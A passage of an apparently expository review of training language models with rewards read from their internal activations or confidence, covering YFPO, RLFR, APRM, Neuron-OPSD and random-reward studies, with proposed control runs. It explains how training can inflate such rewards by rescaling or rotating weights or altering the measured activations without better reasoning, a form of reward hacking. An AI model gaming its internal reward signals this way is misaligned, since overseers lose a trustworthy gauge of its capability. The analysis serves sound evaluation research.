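Le's low learning rate also limits the effect. Three passes through about 10,000 pairs, in batches of eight, make about 3,750 updates. Le's optimizer changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in each update, so the total change is at most about 0.004. If a typical weight is around 0.02, the up projection could grow by up to a fifth, which is enough to affect the margin but far less than a hundredfold increase. Comparing the lengths of *u_j* and *v_j* before and after training would show whether any rescaling occurred.

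### What pairing prevents

Le argues in the first version that using the difference between two responses' scores reduces the incentive to just amplify activations. It does reduce the incentive, but doesn't remove it. With scores of 0.50 and 0.45, doubling every activation would add 0.50 to a reward based on the preferred response alone, but only 0.05 to a reward based on the difference. Using the difference also cancels any increase that is the same for both responses.

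But it doesn't remove the shortcut, even if the margin starts out negative, because each neuron can have its own *c*. Suppose one neuron averages 0.60 on preferred responses and 0.50 on rejected ones, while another averages 0.30 and 0.50. Their margins are +0.10 and −0.20, for an average of −0.05. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 still leaves the model's outputs identical, but changes the margins to +1.00 and −0.02, for an average of +0.49.

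The bonus therefore has no upper limit if at least one of the 1,024 neurons is more active on preferred responses, on average over the training data. With so many neurons, this is almost certain even if none of them has anything to do with good reasoning.

One could repair the score by multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's value vector, which shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows, so the product stays the same. However, two neurons could still score highly while their contributions cancel out. If one adds (10, 0) to the residual stream and the other adds (−10, 0), both look very active, but their contributions sum to zero.

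### The cap in the later version

The later version of YFPO uses the layer's output coordinates after the down projection, where the factor *c* has already cancelled, but these coordinates can also be rescaled. Li and Shen show that multiplying the whole residual stream by a positive number *g* does not change the model's function, because the normalization before each layer removes the factor. However, it makes every output coordinate, and therefore every unstandardized score, *g* times as large.

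Standardizing the scores within each batch cancels this factor, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Le adds to avoid dividing by zero. It also limits the bonus. Let *d* be the average standardized score of the preferred responses. The batch has as many rejected responses as preferred ones and its mean score is zero, so the rejected responses average −*d* and the average margin is 2*d*. The average squared score is 1 and can't be smaller than *d*², so *d* is at most 1 and the average margin is at most 2.

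Even with the cap, the bonus can have a large effect on the loss. In the run with the highest average accuracy, λ was 1, so the bonus could lower the loss by up to 2. Reducing the DPO loss from its starting value to zero would lower it by only about a third as much.

The margin reaches 2 only when all the preferred responses in a batch have one score and all the rejected responses have another. Suppose a batch contains two pairs, with scores of 0.50 and 0.45 for the first problem and 0.60 and 0.55 for the second. The standard deviation is 0.056, so the average margin is 0.05 / 0.056 = 0.89. If both pairs had scores of 0.55 and 0.50, the raw difference would still be 0.05, but the standard deviation would be 0.025 and the margin would be 2. Training can therefore raise the reward by making the score vary less from problem to problem, even if the gap between good and bad solutions stays the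 same.

At its maximum, the score would perfectly label the training texts as "preferred" or "rejected". A model can learn to label given solutions without learning to write better ones, just as a student can learn to recognise a good proof without being able to write one.

The label might have little to do with the selected coordinates. In any layer where the selection found none, Le averages all the layer's output coordinates instead. Le also accepts that selected neurons may change their role during training.

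Standardization doesn't cancel out every change that leaves behaviour the same. Li and Shen show that rotating the residual stream also preserves behaviour if every layer's weights are rotated to match. Suppose a layer's average output is (0.3, 0.4) on preferred responses and (0.3, 0) on rejected ones, and the score uses only the first coordinate. The margin is zero. A quarter turn changes the outputs to (0.4, −0.3) and (0, −0.3), so the first coordinate now separates the responses perfectly. Qwen2-0.5B uses the same table of numbers to read and write words, which generally rules out an exact rotation, but training might still produce something close to one. As with the gated layer, this is mathematically possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

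### Reading the reward from a frozen copy

Models trained against readings of their own activations have sometimes changed the reading without changing the behaviour it was meant to measure. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues compute their probe-based rewards from a frozen copy of the model, though they leave open whether this would still work with much more training.

When the copy scores the answers that the trained model writes, rescaling or rotating the trained model's weights doesn't affect the reward. The reward becomes a fixed function of the prompt and the answer, as Laidlaw and colleagues assume in their theory. Penalties on changed behaviour can then work, because training can't raise the reward without changing the answers' probabilities.

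The model can still change its text to raise its reward, either by padding solutions with equations or by finding a rare kind of nonsense that activates the copy's neurons. The copy may also become less reliable as the model improves, because researchers will have tested its activations on the original model's answers, not on the new kinds of solution the trained model writes.

Using a frozen copy also removes part of the original reason for looking inside the model, because the copy's activations show how the old model processes an answer, not how the trained model produced it. If the trained model recites a memorised solution, the copy's mathematics neurons will be exactly as active as if the trained model had worked out the same text. The reward depends on the trained model only through the text it writes, so in practice it is a reward model built from old activations.

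Reading activations from the model being trained measures that model's own computation, but training can alter the measurement. A developer could instead reward activations from a frozen copy and use the trained model's activations only for monitoring. If the trained model's activations on a fixed set of texts then changed greatly while its accuracy on new problems did not, the developer would know that those activations had become a poor guide to capability.

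## Training experiments with rewards read from inside the model

In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reported training a language model with rewards read from inside a frozen copy of the same model. Other researchers have since used internal signals to train models in mathematics and science. The researchers report gains in nearly all of these experiments. But some models also improve when their rewards are random, so a gain alone doesn't show that the internal signal caused it.

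### How RLFR works

Goodfire designed its method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. To get labelled examples, Prasad and colleagues first had Google's Gemma 3 12B write long answers to about 21,000 factual prompts on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out nearly 5 million checkable claims, checked each one twice with a web search, and found that 23% were unsupported.

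Gemma then had to maintain, retract or correct each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. Gemma maintained 39% of the claims. Only 15% of its corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. The other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction has dealt with the error. Training then repeats five steps:

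1. The model in training writes long answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The probes flag claims with at least a 70% estimated probability of being false.
3. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 short responses that maintain, retract or correct it.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each response, and the probe for corrections or retractions scores it from the copy's activations.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

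The reward also depends on the frozen copy's written judgment of each response. An illegible response gets −0.2 and a vague one gets 0, regardless of the probes' scores. Because retractions are easier than corrections, Prasad and colleagues multiply retraction scores by 0.65 and add an adjustable penalty that keeps retractions near 40% of the total. With a probe score of 0.8, a correction would earn 0.8 and a retraction at most 0.52.

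Prasad and colleagues give several reasons to trust such a reward. The probes are well calibrated, so responses with a score of 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time. They are also much simpler than a large reward model, so they have fewer ways to fit the labels for the wrong reasons. Because they reuse features that Gemma learned in its original training, they should need fewer examples.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. This 90-fold saving excludes the cost of labeling the data used to train the two reward probes. At Gemini's price of 3.5 cents per response, grading those roughly 660,000 responses would cost about $23,000. That would reduce the saving on a single run to about 13-fold, although a developer could reuse the probes.

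### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, applies to the whole system, including the probes that flag claims while the trained model is answering. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 responses, the system uses the best one, and the model reads it before continuing its answer. Readers can reconstruct the 58% figure from the published averages.

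| | False claims per answer | Points of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| With corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35 |
| Not counting the errors they resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

The 10-point reduction is a side effect, since training rewarded only the short responses to flagged claims. The model still made about 63 claims per answer, so the reduction didn't come from making fewer claims.

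The 35 points come from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. After reading its own correction, the model seems to make later claims more carefully. It also makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer. If false claims fell in proportion, this would explain about 1.1 of the 6.2 false claims that disappeared at this stage.

Much of this effect doesn't require training. When the original Gemma used the same flagging probes and inserted its own corrections, false claims fell from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer. Counting the errors it resolved, the total reduction was about 31%. The trained model reduced errors by about 57% with a single response to each flagged claim, so training with the probe-based reward added roughly 26 percentage points. Choosing the best of 32 responses added about one more.

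The last 13 points come from corrections and retractions that resolved errors. The original model resolved 17% of the false claims that the probes caught, and the trained model resolved 52% with a single response. Some of that improvement came from a change in how often the model maintained, corrected or retracted claims. If the original model had stopped maintaining claims and instead corrected 60% and retracted 40%, it would have resolved about 37% at its old success rates of 15% for corrections and 69% for retractions. The limits on retractions and the absence of any reward for maintaining a claim could have produced that change without the probes. The rest of the improvement suggests that the model also became better at correcting and retracting, which is what the probes were meant to teach.

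The trained model also keeps true claims that the probes wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the time or less, compared with 29% to 44% for the original model. This behavior suits the reward, because the published rules give credit only for successful corrections and retractions. There is about one wrongly flagged claim per answer, and the 58% figure already counts the resulting mistakes. With a less accurate detector, the same behavior would do much more harm.

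Gemini provided both the labels for the probes and the final grades, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. They also used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, first with the frozen copy's activations and then with the trained model's, and the success rates were almost identical. Training had therefore not made the model's own activations less useful to the probes, even though the model was trained against the same probes on the frozen copy.

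RLFR is good evidence that a probe can provide a useful training reward, but the evidence concerns factual claims. After training, the model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.0% on GSM8K and fell from 23.3% to 23.0% on the MATH problems. RLFR's probes learned from millions of labelled claims and can give any activation a positive or negative weight, whereas YFPO assumes that more activity in the chosen neurons is better.

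### Scoring attention patterns in mathematics

The Attention Process Reward Model (APRM) applies an internal reward directly to mathematical reasoning. Han and colleagues argue that different internal processes can produce the same text. They train a network of about 46 million parameters to score a solution from the language model's activations and attention patterns. The network compresses these into 64 learned "concepts" and a map of how strongly the concepts are connected.

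The network learns from pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain its success. It is penalized during training unless it scores the right solution at least 0.2 higher than the wrong one. Han and colleagues also scramble or add noise to the attention patterns of correct solutions and train the network to score the originals higher than the altered versions.

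During reinforcement learning, they add the score to the ordinary advantage:

$$A_i = A_i^{\mathrm{outcome}} + \beta\,(s_i - \bar{s})$$

where *s_i* is the score of solution *i*, *s̄* is the average for the group and β is the strength of the internal reward. Suppose two correct solutions both have an outcome advantage of 1. If their scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the group average is 0.4 and β is 0.3, their advantages become 1.15 and 1.03. The solution with the better internal score gets a little more encouragement.

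Han and colleagues read the activations from the model being trained and periodically retrain the scoring network on that model's latest solutions. The score affects only how strongly training encourages each solution's tokens. No gradient passes through the activations, which removes the direct incentive to inflate them that YFPO creates. The internal reward applies only when a group contains both right and wrong solutions, so it can't help when every attempt fails.

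The results below are averages over four mathematics tests. GSPO and GPG are alternatives to GRPO.

| Model and method | Accuracy per attempt | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 33.4% → 34.8% | 52.6% → 56.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSPO | 33.2% → 34.2% | 52.8% → 54.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPG | 34.5% → 35.0% | 54.4% → 58.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 45.5% → 45.7% | 61.7% → 65.1% |
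| Qwen3-4B, GPG | 46.4% → 47.0% | 63.9% → 65.8% |

The reported gain of 2.88 points is the average increase in the share of problems solved at least once. Accuracy per attempt rose by an average of only 0.77 points. Both measures rose in all five comparisons, which is encouraging, but two of the four tests are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the AMC test has 40, yet each counts as much in the average as the 500 problems in MATH500. For the smaller model trained with GRPO, solving two more problems on AIME and one more on AMC accounts for two-thirds of the 3.35-point gain.

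Han and colleagues also trained this model with five values of β, from 0.1 to 0.5. The resulting models solved 8, 5, 8, 7 and 6 AIME problems at least once, compared with 6 for GRPO alone. On MATH500, they averaged 78.3%, below GRPO's 78.6%. The results show no clear trend with β, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are about as large as the reported gains. The main results use β = 0.3, which did best on several of the same tests, so some of the advantage may also come from choosing that value.

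It's also unclear how much the attention patterns contribute. Shuffling them lowered the network's accuracy at ranking right solutions above wrong ones from 78.6% to 62.5%, but this drop may partly reflect training, which explicitly taught the network to give altered attention a low score. A version without that part of the training ranked solutions almost as well while hardly using attention. Its accuracy was 76.4%, and shuffling lowered it only to 76.2%. With a different model, Qwen3.5-2B, a network of similar size that used only the activations was right in 84.4% of mathematical pairs, compared with 91.9% for APRM. Attention may therefore add something, although the two networks also differed in how they combined information from different tokens.

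Another language model, GLM-5.1, rated the reasoning in 1,200 solutions from each of two models. Among correct solutions, the correlation between APRM's score and the overall rating was 0.40 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger one. Some correlation remained after Han and colleagues accounted for the problem, correctness and length, which is evidence that APRM's score reflects more than the final answer. However, GLM-5.1 was given only the text of each solution, so the result can't show that APRM detects good reasoning that the text doesn't reveal, which is what APRM was built to do.

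The method also raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy per attempt by 1.3 points on mathematics and 1.6 points on code. Its effect on solution length ranged from 17% shorter in one comparison to 22% longer in another, so a general preference for brevity doesn't explain the gains.

*SparseRM* (2025) predicts which responses people prefer from a model's internal features. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the relevant features and trains a small network to combine them into a score. It outperformed most ordinary reward models on three preference tasks while training less than 1% as many parameters. This makes it an efficient way to score responses, but predicting preferences is a different task from teaching a model to reason.

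### Choosing training questions by neuron count

An internal signal can also guide training without serving as a reward. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes Neuron-OPSD, a method that uses neuron activity to choose which questions a model trains on and which examples it sees. The method does not need correct answers.

A model answers every question in a collection. The method then counts how many different neurons each answer uses, much as Chen and colleagues did, but takes the top 5,000 neurons for each token instead of the top 500. It keeps the 20% of questions with the lowest counts. For each of these, it also finds the ten other questions whose answers used the most similar sets of neurons.

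Training uses two versions of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees the ten similar questions with the model's own answers. As the student writes, training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. If the examples improve the teacher's predictions, the student can learn to make those predictions without the examples.

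Chen and Li found that the model was more likely to get questions with higher neuron counts wrong. As with many probes, this probably reflects the difficulty of the question. That would be a serious weakness in a reward for individual answers, but it's less of a problem here because the method chooses questions. The low-count questions were easy for the model, which already answered 92% to 99% of them correctly, compared with 71% to 80% of the test questions in the same four sciences.

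Answers to easy questions are reliable to train on, but the model has little to learn from them. Chen and Li tried training on the 20% of questions with the highest counts instead, and found no significant difference in accuracy or calibration. They conclude that the neuron count is informative but isn't enough by itself to choose training data.

They also ran a useful control, replacing the ten neuron-matched examples with random ones from the same science. All their experiments used Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

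| Subject | Before training | Random examples | Neuron-matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 72.1% | 68.5% | 72.0% |
| Biology | 74.0% | 74.1% | 74.0% |
| Materials science | 71.1% | 73.8% | 73.4% |
| Physics | 80.2% | 82.0% | 83.1% |

Neuron matching did better than random choice in two subjects and slightly worse in the other two. Most of its overall advantage came from chemistry, where it avoided a loss but didn't improve on the original model. Chen and Li suggest that matching helps most when a subject contains very different kinds of problem, and their case studies support this. For a chemistry question about breaking down polymers, all ten matched examples concerned the same subject, whereas the matches for a simple physics question about force were an unrelated mixture.

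A general change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions seems to explain the 2.9-point gain in physics better than the physics examples do. The model gained 2.7 points in physics after training on biology and 2.8 after training on a task about feedback in education. A rival method, which rewards answers that agree with the model's majority vote, raised physics accuracy by about 3 points whatever the training subject. Chen and Li attribute the physics gain to the examples making the teacher more certain, but they found no such effect in biology.

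The largest gain was in the education task, where the model judges the quality of feedback. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 72.2%. Training on other subjects had much smaller effects, which suggests the gain is specific to the training data. But Chen and Li ran the random-example control only for the four sciences, so it's unclear whether neuron matching produced the gain. Averaged over all training subjects and tests, Neuron-OPSD scored 73.5% and the majority-vote method 73.3%, compared with 72.4% before training.

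### Rewarding a model's own confidence

A model's confidence in its own words is another signal that needs no correct answers. It comes from the model's output probabilities instead of its neurons, but the model in training produces the signal, so training can raise it directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tracked what happens when developers use it as a reward. They tested three versions, one of which is the negative of the average entropy:

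$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *H_t* measures the model's uncertainty about token *t*. If the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. The reward rises whether or not the favoured token is right.

The other versions reward the average log-probability of the chosen tokens and "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and tested them every 20 steps. These are some of the results on MATH500.

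| Model and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

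One reward had raised the first model's score by almost 6 points after 20 steps, but after 80 steps the score was 7 points lower than at the start. With the other two rewards, this model's training collapsed by step 40. Zhang and colleagues say scores usually rise early and then decline, but there were exceptions. The entropy reward raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500 by almost 20 points, although the model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 50% to 31%. The model with extra mathematical training kept improving on GSM8K and MATH500 under all three rewards, apart from small dips.

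Most of the early gain in the first model came from the format of its answers. The test counted an answer only if the model put it in a box. Before training, the model reached the right answer to 291 problems but put only 260 of these answers in the proper format. After 20 steps, it reached 289 right answers and formatted 288 of them properly. Its score rose by 28 problems although it solved two fewer. After 40 steps, the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (Zhang and colleagues give 235, but the separate counts in their table add up to 261, which also matches the reported accuracy.)

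They argue that confidence helps at first because some models keep doubting a correct answer until they reach the length limit. For example, Qwen3-1.7B found the remainder in a division problem, then kept checking whether to write it as −13x + 3 or 3 − 13x. Further training makes the model too sure of its first attempt. After 80 steps with the entropy reward, it left out a term on the same problem and stated the wrong answer without checking it. Most of the models also used words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" less often as training went on.

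A model's initial uncertainty seems to affect how much it can gain. Zhang and colleagues mixed the weights of an ordinary model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with an initial entropy of about 0.49 or more improved substantially, while those at 0.44 or less barely improved. This supports their explanation, but mixing weights also changes other things, such as how well the model follows formatting instructions.

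### A second source of supervision

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) blame such collapses on having the same model write the answers and supply the signal used to judge them. A model rewarded for confidence can repeat predictable strings, and a model rewarded for agreeing with its majority vote can learn to give the same wrong answer every time. *Co-rewarding* adds a second source of supervision to prevent this.

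One version of Co-rewarding uses two wordings of each question. The majority answer to each wording serves as the correct answer for the other. Another version takes the majority answer from a slowly updated copy of the model, so a sudden change in the model can't immediately change which answers are rewarded. A third version combines the two. All three make it harder for the model to earn rewards with a trick, but they can still reward a mistake that the model makes consistently.

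Zhang and colleagues report that training remained stable, with an average improvement of 3.31% over other self-rewarding methods. For Qwen3-8B-Base, however, the differences on MATH500 were small. The three versions scored between 80.8% and 81.4%, compared with 80.2% for self-certainty and 82.6% for rewards based on correct answers.

The gains on GSM8K are larger but harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 27.8% to 93.7% with rephrased questions, but only to 87.3% with rewards based on correct answers. Majority votes can't be more accurate than the correct answers, so something else must explain the advantage, perhaps the extra variety in the questions. The starting score is also suspiciously low, since the same model already solved 72.4% of MATH500, whose problems are much harder. Much of the improvement probably came from following the test's instructions better.

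### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gain in accuracy can mislead about the quality of a reward. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers, 24.1 points with rewards for matching a wrong answer and 21.4 points with random rewards. The wrong-answer and random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

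Random rewards contain no information about which solutions are good. If a coin toss decides each reward, right and wrong solutions both have an average advantage of zero. The improvement must therefore come from some other effect of training on this particular model.

*Spurious Rewards* suggests that one cause is clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, training stops raising a token's probability from 0.10 once it reaches 0.12. The upper limit never affects a token that starts at 0.90, because a 20% rise would take it to 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. This model often solved problems by writing code it couldn't run, and was more accurate when it did. Code appeared in about 65% of its solutions before training and more than 90% afterwards.

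Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the questions in MATH500 from their first 60%, but none of those in a newer test. When the model was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and wrong ones did not. The two explanations are compatible, since training might reinforce both useful habits and memorised answers.

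Le, Han and colleagues, and Chen and Li all used neuron-based rewards with Qwen models, and most of the mathematics results come from public tests. These models differ from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and may not react to random rewards in the same way. But without a random-reward run on the same model, nobody can tell how much of a gain comes from the internal signal.

### The control runs that would explain a gain

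A convincing experiment would compare the full method with several runs that each remove one possible explanation. The most basic control omits the internal reward but keeps the same data, number of training steps and tuning effort. Han and colleagues ran this comparison for APRM, and Le ran it for YFPO. Prasad and colleagues compared RLFR with an untrained model that used the same probes to flag claims, but they didn't train a model with only the format and retraction rules. Such a run would test how much of the improvement came from the new mix of corrections and retractions.

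In the random-neuron control, the random set should match the selected neurons in number per layer and have activations of similar size, because larger activations would produce a larger reward. The equivalent control for a probe is to train it on randomly reassigned labels. The resulting reward would still depend on the model's activations but contain no information about correctness.

Shuffling the scores among solutions to the same problem removes the connection between a solution and its reward. If four solutions had internal scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the control would reassign those scores at random. The mean, the spread and the size of the advantages would stay the same, so any remaining gain would have to come from side effects like those in *Spurious Rewards*. Han and colleagues shuffled attention patterns to test their scoring network, but they didn't train a language model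 on shuffled scores.

A text-only reward tests whether developers need to look inside the model. It should come from a scorer of similar size, trained on the same labels but given only the words of the solution. Simpler versions could use the solution's length or number of equations. Prasad and colleagues came close to this control when they chose the best of 256 responses to each false claim. Choosing with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the errors than choosing with Gemma's own written ratings. This is good evidence that the probes found information that Gemma couldn't express when asked. But Gemma wasn't trained on Gemini's labels to produce its ratings, so a small text classifier trained on those labels would have been a stronger comparison. This test, like the one in which the dopamine-neuron probe chose between steps in a solution, used the scores to select responses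 and not to train the model.

Researchers should also repeat the training with several seeds. Prasad and colleagues report results for three seeds, but these appear to be repeated evaluations of one trained model, not separate training runs. Testing models from different families shows whether a gain depends on one family's tendencies or training data. Zhang and colleagues tested Co-rewarding on Qwen and Llama models, but that method uses majority votes instead of activations.

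| Control | YFPO | RLFR | APRM | Neuron-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training without the internal signal | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Random neurons or an equivalent | No | No | No | Random examples, four subjects only |
| Training on shuffled scores | No | No | No | No |
| Text-only scoring | No | For choosing responses only | No | No |
| Several training seeds | No | None reported | None reported | None reported |
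| More than one model family | No | No | No | No |

A thorough test of YFPO would compare the full method with plain DPO and with versions that use random neurons, neuron scores shuffled among the responses, or a bonus based on a text-only score. YFPO's gradient passes through the activations, so the text-only version would need a score that training can influence, such as the probability the model gives to equations. Ten seeds for each of the five methods would require 50 runs of about 3,750 updates each, or 100 runs with a second model family. These runs would be expensive for a large model but not for the half-billion-parameter model that Le used.
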